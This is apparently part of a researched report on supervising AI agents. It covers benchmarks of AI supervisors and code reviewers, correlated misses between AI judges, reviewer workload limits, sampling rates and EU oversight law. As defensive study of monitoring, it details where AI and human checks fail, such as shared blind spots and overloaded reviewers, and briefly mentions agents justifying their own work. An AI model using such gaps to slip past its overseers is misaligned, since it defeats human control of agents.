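An AI reviewer can write a convincing but wrong explanation of a failure. *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests explanations by acting on them. It simulates an online retailer where agents pay refunds, cancel orders, send emails and correct stock records, and ordinary software checks the final result.

When a run fails, a second model reads the record, picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the retailer to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue alone, five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try anyway:

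causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. It completed the task in one of five attempts after the original email and in all five after a corrected one, so the diagnosis scored 80 points for the 80-percentage-point increase in the success rate. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models averaged 51 points, but the differences between the models were too small to rank them.

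In a second test, five models each supervised 87 runs without knowing how they would end. Of these runs, 62 were on course to fail. Before every irreversible step, such as a refund, the model could let the agent proceed or substitute another action, but it could intervene only once per run. The score subtracts five points for every intervention to account for the disruption it causes.

| Supervisor | Net damage prevented | Gain on failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs |
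|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 3 |

The best supervisor raised the success rate across all 87 runs by about 33 percentage points, though interruptions reduced that gain by 3.5 points. Each of the five supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they seem to have been much better at noticing trouble than at fixing it with one action. This makes them more promising for alerting human reviewers to problems than for replacing them.

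However, most runs in the test were heading for failure. Suppose instead that only 1% of a company's runs fail. Out of 1,000 runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash would step in on nearly all of the 10 bad ones, but at its false alarm rate of 2 in 25 it would also interrupt about 79 good ones. Only one alarm in nine would be real, and the net score would fall to roughly zero. This calculation depends on the five-point penalty, which was chosen rather than measured, and on a false alarm rate from just 25 runs. Still, a supervisor that does very well when most runs are failing could easily interrupt too many good runs when failures are rare.

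A company could also pick the wrong supervisor if it chose the model that writes the best post-mortems. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points when diagnosing the 62 failures afterwards, but only 31 when it had to prevent them. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the leader, so checking every irreversible action may be affordable.

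All the failures came from small models in one simulated business. Stronger agents probably make subtler mistakes, and *ReplayRCA* can't show how well these supervisors would catch them.

### AI code review in ordinary work

Code review provides the best evidence on real work. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best AI reviewers found about a third of the defects. The projects had accepted all of these changes, so the defects had been missed by whatever checks there were at the time.

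*SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested models on 350 code changes that human reviewers had commented on, and no model found more than 31% of the issues those reviewers had flagged. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also observes that AI reviews often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviews do. AI reviewers therefore seem useful alongside human reviewers but poor replacements for them. The best models in *CR-Bench-v2* were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and newer models may well do better.

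*SWE-PRBench* also found that all eight of its models did worse as they received more context. This weakens the argument that AI reviewers will be thorough because they can read everything. A reviewer given the whole trace may miss an error it would have caught in a short extract.

Teams can easily overestimate an AI reviewer if they judge it by its comments. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Counting how many comments developers act on has a similar weakness. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a company where developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved, and notes that closing a comment doesn't prove anyone fixed the problem.

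Meta's results are the most encouraging. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe a system called ARCTIC that compares what a developer wanted with what the coding agent did:

- One model infers the developer's intent from the conversation with the agent and related documents, without seeing the code.
- Another describes what the code does, without seeing the agent's own summary.
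- A third compares the two descriptions and scores how far the agent drifted.

A separate tool picks out the few parts of a change that most need a person's attention. The second model doesn't see the agent's summary, so its description comes from the code. This is a good answer to the worry about agents justifying their own work. The drift scores agreed closely with those of human annotators, and in the rollout they reduced misalignment between code and intent by an additional 5.76 points.

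Meta also reports no defects attributed to changes that their authors reviewed with the tool. This evidence is limited because a defect counts only after somebody notices it and traces it to a particular change, and because Meta was evaluating its own system.

Results from open projects are less positive. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found more signs of poor review in projects that adopted AI reviewers early and used them on over 90% of changes. The clearest sign was that the same reviewer handled change after change, which may narrow the range of feedback. But an AI account that reviews nearly everything automatically raises this measure, so the finding is weak evidence of how many errors got through.

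### Why shared mistakes matter

If one AI reviewer misses too much, an organization can add a second, but how much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same cases. Suppose each misses 11% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's classifier did in the experiment with professional testers. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 11% of the 11% that the first let through, so about 1.2% get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, 11% still get through.

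For anything in between, let *m* be each reviewer's miss rate and *r* the correlation between their misses:

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Dangerous actions that both miss |
|---|---:|
| 0 (independent) | 1.2% |
| 0.39 | 5.0% |
| 1 (the same cases) | 11.0% |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured between pairs of language models. Nine models from seven developers each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* is the number of judges, their votes are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

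*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The figure could not exceed about 2.6, however many similar models were added to the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel. More elaborate ways of counting the votes hardly helped.

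Kohli chose many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these "mistakes" are arguably reasonable readings. Models also tend to make similar mistakes in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. The human figures come from earlier research, so the difference may partly reflect different questions.

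Choosing better models doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same developer or with the same architecture. A company that replaces both reviewers with stronger models will probably have fewer errors, but the second reviewer may catch a smaller share of those the first one misses.

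AI review can still be useful when the reviewer and the agent tend to make the same mistakes. In the *ReplayRCA* test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the second-best supervisor, although the same model produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. Reviewing an action is a different task from choosing it, so review may catch a lapse even if it can't fix a gap in the model's knowledge.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent check either. Anthropic's human testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that its classifier missed, so using both would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

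A check that works differently is likely to help more than another AI's opinion. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring when AI judges tend to accept the same false claims, then checking risky approvals against sources instead of relying on the judges' agreement. In the refund case, a simple program that compares the payment with the price of the damaged item would catch the mistake even if every language model overlooked it.

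### How many agents can an expert support?

Economists have an older argument for why machines could stretch an expert's time. In the knowledge hierarchy, a model that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, workers handle the problems they can solve and pass the rest to an expert, who never has to deal with routine cases. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to this model. Let *z* be the share of problems a worker can solve, and *h* the expert's time per request for help, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. One expert can then support this many workers:

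*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

An expert can support many more agents when the agents are better. If *h* is 0.1, an expert can support 50 agents that solve 80% of their problems, or 200 that solve 95%.

The formula assumes that agents either solve a problem or pass it on. They never hand in a wrong answer that looks right, so nobody spends time checking. Suppose instead that the expert has to check every answer that the agents don't pass on, and each check takes *c*:

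*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*) + *cz*)

If a check takes half as long as a request for help (*c* = 0.05), the expert can support 17 of the weaker agents or 19 of the better ones. Even if the agents were perfect, the expert could support only 20 while still checking them all. If an AI reviewer did nine-tenths of the checks, the expert could support about 100 of the better agents, but any errors the AI reviewer missed would go through.

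*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) includes confident AI errors and checking time in a full version of the model. As AI improves, the number of workers per expert first falls and later rises. The workers in this ratio are human, so it doesn't measure how many agents a person can supervise. But the result suggests that companies that cut experts as soon as they adopt AI may be doing so too early.

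Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that verification becomes the scarce resource. Computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, but checking it still takes experienced people's time. Checking costs most when mistakes take years to appear, as in corporate strategy. They expect companies to deploy agents whose work nobody can afford to check, and warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence if the checking AI tends to miss the same errors as the AI it checks. The share of work that looks verified can then stay high while more errors get through.

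The three theories differ mainly in what they assume about checking:

| Theory | Assumption about checking |
|---|---|
| Ide and Talamàs | Experts spend time only on problems that workers pass to them. |
| Xu and colleagues | Checking AI output takes people's time and requires knowledge of the subject. |
| Catalini and colleagues | Human checks stay expensive, and AI checks are cheap but share the worker's mistakes. |

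None of these assumptions fits every job. Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to verify, so the optimistic formula is roughly right for them. Reid and colleagues call software an exception among agents' jobs because programs can check much of the output, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner to check it. If even code reviewers miss two-thirds of known defects, AI review of contracts could easily be worse.

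Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI reviewers make many of the same mistakes, but they don't measure how many. With the correlation Kohli found, a second AI reviewer would still cut missed errors from 11% to 5%. Two reviewers whose mistakes were independent would miss far fewer, but adding the second reviewer takes no expert time except to deal with false alarms.

### What people still have to do

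People have to decide what counts as correct, because there is often no agreed standard for an AI reviewer to apply. When three expert developers labeled the same 60 AI review comments for *CR-Bench-v2*, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants changed their own idea of a correct answer while the agent was working. An AI reviewer can enforce a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the damaged item, but a person has to choose that rule and take responsibility when it leads to bad outcomes for customers.

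People also have to test the AI reviewers on known errors. The test should record which errors each reviewer misses, since two reviewers with the same miss rate may or may not catch the errors the other misses. It also has to be fairly large, because with 100 planted errors, a reviewer whose true miss rate is 11% will usually miss between 5 and 17. Another language model can help run the test, but it shouldn't be the only source of the right answers, because it may make the same mistakes as the reviewers.

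Finally, someone needs the power to overrule the AI reviewer, both to stop actions it approved and to allow actions it blocked. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes relying on Anthropic's classifier for routine work but checking every action by hand when an agent can change live systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens."

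## Designing work so that people can keep up

An engineer can check every action on live systems by hand only while there are few actions to check. If a company first decides how many agents to run and then expects its reviewers to keep up, the reviewers will eventually have to rush. It is safer to work out how many careful reviews people can do, then limit the agents to that much work.

### Setting a limit and keeping to it

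In their August 2026 report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load per reviewer, risk level and time period. If the agents exceed it, the system has to slow them down, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. A company should choose between these options in advance. Otherwise reviewers will probably spend less time on each case, because that can happen without anyone deciding it.

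The hypothetical company's five reviewers can do at most 300 careful reviews a day. Planning for 240, or 80% of capacity, would leave room for hours when more work than usual arrives.

Suppose the agents start sending 400 requests a day. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue automatically limits new requests, because a waiting agent can't send any. If the agents carry on with other tasks, the backlog grows by at least 100 requests a day, and after ten working days it would take the reviewers more than three days to clear. In that case, the company would have to cap the number of requests.

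Seven reviewers could just about handle 400 requests, but training the two extra reviewers may take years. Pausing agents is faster, but about a quarter of them would have to stop, and their owners will argue about which ones unless somebody has ranked the agents beforehand.

The company could also get under the limit by reclassifying actions so that fewer need review, but the people who want their agents to run faster shouldn't make that decision.

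### Knowing when reviewers are overloaded

Reid and colleagues list several measures to track. Each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of requests in the queue | Requests wait longer | A short burst of work |
| Time per review | Reviews get shorter | Simpler requests or better tools |
| Override rate | Reviewers reject less | The agents have improved |
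| Seeded-error detection | Reviewers catch fewer planted mistakes | The new planted mistakes are harder |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for combinations such as shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate, or reviews of complicated work that take no longer than reviews of simple work. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to judge performance, and that people adapt to whatever managers measure. A reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the window open while doing something else.

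Seeded errors are harder to game because the company knows the right answer. Planting three a day would take up 1% of the 300 daily reviews and give about 60 results a month. If reviewers' true catch rate is 80%, the measured monthly rate will usually fall between 70% and 90%. That is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a small decline, and a dozen results per reviewer are too few to tell much about any one person. The company also needs a way to block a planted action if a reviewer approves it.

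### Limits on alarms in industrial plants

Control rooms in refineries and power plants have explicit limits of this kind. The main references are EEMUA 191, an industry guide, and ISA 18.2, an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives their shared target as about one alarm per operator every ten minutes. The reasoning is that an operator needs around ten minutes to assess a problem, act on it and see the plant respond. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a "flood", and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one. About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

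The target applies to each operator's console, which exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* equates with that operator's span of control. It limits how often the plant interrupts a person, not how many machines that person is responsible for. This seems like the right model for agents too, since ten agents that rarely need a decision can be less work than two that constantly do. At one request every ten minutes, a reviewer who takes eight minutes per case would handle 48 cases in an eight-hour day and be busy 80% of the time.

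The number itself has a weak scientific basis. According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. Many plants have also missed them by a wide margin. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the EEMUA recommendations with what operators actually faced:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
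|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The target is achievable, though. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met it during normal operation.

The Energy Institute also describes a gas plant in Longford, Australia, that ignored the limit. Explosions there in 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300–400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. Missed alarms were only one of the investigators' findings, so this case doesn't show that fewer alarms would have prevented the explosions.

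At another plant, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. A company whose reviewers are overloaded should therefore check whether a few agents or rules generate most of the requests. Fixing those could cost much less than hiring more reviewers.

An alarm is supposed to mean that something is wrong, but most requests from agents are for harmless actions, so a reviewer could receive only one request every ten minutes and still stop paying attention.

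### Deciding which actions people see

Reid and colleagues suggest sorting actions into risk tiers. Automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. People should review actions that have a large impact, can't be undone, affect someone outside the organization, or are new to the agent, as well as any action the agent has low confidence in.

Suppose 10% of the hypothetical company's actions are high-risk. With 50 agents, people review all 200 high-risk actions a day and have 100 reviews left for a random sample of the other 1,800.

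| Agents | High-risk actions per day | Reviews left for the rest |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 200 | 100 of 1,800 |
| 60 | 240 | 60 of 2,160 |
| 75 | 300 | 0 of 2,700 |
| 100 | 400 | None, and 100 high-risk actions go unreviewed |

Above 75 agents, the high-risk actions alone exceed the reviewers' capacity. The sample of low-risk actions shrinks long before that, and at 75 agents nobody is checking whether the actions labeled low-risk are low-risk. If the company wants to keep sampling 100 actions a day and plans for only 240 reviews, it can review 140 high-risk actions a day. That is the number 35 agents produce, and the company already has more agents than that.

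Reviewers don't necessarily catch more errors when actions are sorted into risk tiers. If 1% of actions in both tiers contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, they catch 1.6 a day in the high-risk tier and 0.8 in the sample. The total of 2.4 is the same as when they chose all 300 actions at random, but most of the errors they now catch would have done a lot of damage or been hard to undo.

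People may also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model labeled 125 coding-agent actions three times, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer. It labeled 45 of the actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. If employees differed this much, they would send very different amounts of work to the same queue. Written examples for each tier would probably help them agree.

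### What a random sample can find

If 1% of the low-risk actions have a fault, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If reviewers recognize only 80% of the faults they see, the chance of finding one in a day falls to 55%, but over five working days it rises to 98%. Sampling is therefore a decent way to discover a recurring problem within a week, but it stops few individual errors, because about 18 of the 1,800 daily actions are faulty and the sample contains only one of them on average.

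Even if reviewers check a sample of 100 actions without error and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be more than 50 faulty actions a day.

Sampling two actions from each of the 50 agents can work better than sampling 100 from all the agents' actions combined. Suppose one agent gets half of its 36 low-risk actions wrong and the others make no mistakes. The overall fault rate is still 1%, but the chance that the sample includes a fault rises from 63% to about 76%. Sampling this way also means that somebody looks at every agent every day.

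### Reviewing batches and plans

Reviewers can cover more actions if they look at related ones together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing a person all the changes at once. An accountant who sees 20 proposed invoice corrections side by side may notice that one is ten times larger than the rest, which would be hard to spot in 20 separate prompts. The review only protects the company if it happens before the corrections take effect. Reviewers can also miss a bad action in a long batch of good ones.

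People can step in even earlier by reviewing the plan. In half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the visible failure typically came much later. This suggests that human attention is most useful near the start. But at most 37 of the 95 errors arose while the agents were receiving or planning the task. Another 34 arose while the agents were carrying it out, so reviewing the plan would not have caught them.

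*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a few decisive human reviews of AI agents that carried out social science research projects, from choosing a question to drafting the manuscript. A person decided on the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and whether to publish, while ordinary code prepared the data and ran the statistics. Critical failures occurred in 16 of 100 runs with both changes, compared with 72 of 100 when the agents worked alone.

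The human decisions explain only part of the improvement, since ordinary code also replaced code that the agents had written. A further 80 runs suggest that both changes helped. Even with both, 35% of the runs lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on the three decisions, so the experiment can't show that this kind of review takes less attention than approving many small steps.

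### When more review could make things worse

It might seem safest to send people every action they have time to look at. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives a reason to doubt this, using a simulation from June 2026. Its 125 coding-agent actions are deliberately hard to judge, and the author labeled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A set of rules and a language model give each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer who gets tired:

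reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. The share of dangerous actions caught then falls to 60% by the 45th review and to 20% from the 65th onwards. Escalating more actions helps catch the scoring system's mistakes, but escalating too many wears the reviewer out.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when escalating everything |
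|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything is less safe than escalating some. But the author assumed the fatigue and didn't measure it in anyone. If reviewers stayed equally reliable, each extra review would be another chance to catch a problem, and escalating everything would always be safest. The result depends entirely on whether doing more reviews makes the later ones worse, and by how much. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers offers only weak support for that decline.

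Real people also make mistakes when they are fresh and recover after a break, but the formula allows for neither. Two-thirds of the simulated actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so the best share to escalate in practice could be much lower than 64%. The simulation is a good argument for measuring reviewers under different loads, but its percentages shouldn't guide anyone's settings.

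### How much review a particular agent needs

The right amount of review also depends on how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. If the confidence was below a threshold, the case counted as going to a person. They calculated the reliability of the whole arrangement as:

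reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half, aiming for at least 76% reliability.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
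| Share of cases needing human review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Right among unreviewed answers | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The third row follows from the formula and the other results. The two systems were almost equally accurate alone, but Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An ordinary accuracy benchmark would not have shown this difference. On 2,000 actions a day, the gap would be 192 reviews, more than three people's work. Even a review rate of 29.6% would mean 592 reviews a day, almost twice what the hypothetical company can do.

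The comparison is less exact than the percentages make it look. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were also equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative than MiniMax's. Yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases but only 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the threshold available to Qwen was much stricter than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

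The bigger weakness is *h*, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90% without having people review the cases. GPT-5.4's policy would still meet the target if people got 80.5% of reviewed cases right, and Sonnet 5's would if they got 67.7% right. Even the lower figure may be optimistic for some work, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only 39% of hidden defects. The formula also holds reviewers' accuracy constant however many cases they get, whereas *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes that accuracy depends on caseload. A company would have to test its own reviewers to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

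### Four ways to organize review

A company has to decide which actions people review and where the reviewers work. Reviewers can approve each action or supervise by exception, and they can work in a central team or within each unit. A company can combine either kind of review with either location.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Complete on paper | Every action waits | Very high: 34 reviewers for 2,000 actions a day | People approve without reading |
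| Supervision by exception | Only what the agent or a rule flags | None for most actions | Low | Nobody flags the error |
| Central review team | Similar across units | Shorter queues | Dedicated staff, who need to learn each unit's work | Reviewers miss errors that a specialist would notice |
| Reviewers within each unit | Varies between units | Long in busy units | Some reviewers sit idle while others are overloaded | Reviewers go easy on work their unit wants approved |

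The difference in delay between the last two can be large. Suppose five units each have one reviewer who receives 48 requests a day and takes eight minutes per review. Under the same random-arrival assumptions as before, a decision takes 40 minutes on average. If the same five people share one queue of 240 requests, the average drops to about 12 minutes, because a request waits only when all five are busy.

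This advantage disappears if the central reviewers are slower because they don't know the work. At ten minutes per review instead of eight, all five would be busy all day and the queue would grow without limit. Local reviewers may also know that a supplier always bills twice in December, or that a customer's odd request is normal. A central team, however, can more easily notice problems between agents in different units, such as the refund and loyalty agents that both compensated the same customer.

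A mixture is probably best for many companies. Reviewers within each unit could handle high-risk actions that require specialist knowledge, while a small central team could sample the rest, plant the test errors and help units with long queues. The central team would have less reason than the unit's own reviewers to approve work just to keep it moving.

These judgments are inferences from separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic's and Yan's experiments tested individuals who approved actions, not teams, and the queueing figures are calculations. A direct comparison of the arrangements under the same workload is still missing. A company with many similar units could run one by randomly assigning units to different arrangements, giving each unit the same number of reviewer hours and deliberately planted errors, and comparing how many errors the units stop and how long decisions take.

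### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that pays refunds for cookware probably wouldn't. Article 14, as Mishcon de Reya and SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* quote it, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

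- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could arguably include enough time, and a company that gave a trained reviewer 800 approvals a day would have trouble defending itself. But the article doesn't mention time, so regulators or courts would have to decide whether it is required.

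The Act sets no ratio of agents to people. Article 26 leaves an organization free to arrange its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*). The Act's closest equivalent to a staffing rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two qualified people generally have to confirm a match separately before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

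The oversight duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products.

The rule about relying too much on AI may also be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause overreliance. A provider can warn reviewers that they may come to trust the AI too much, but the company that employs them decides how many cases they get.
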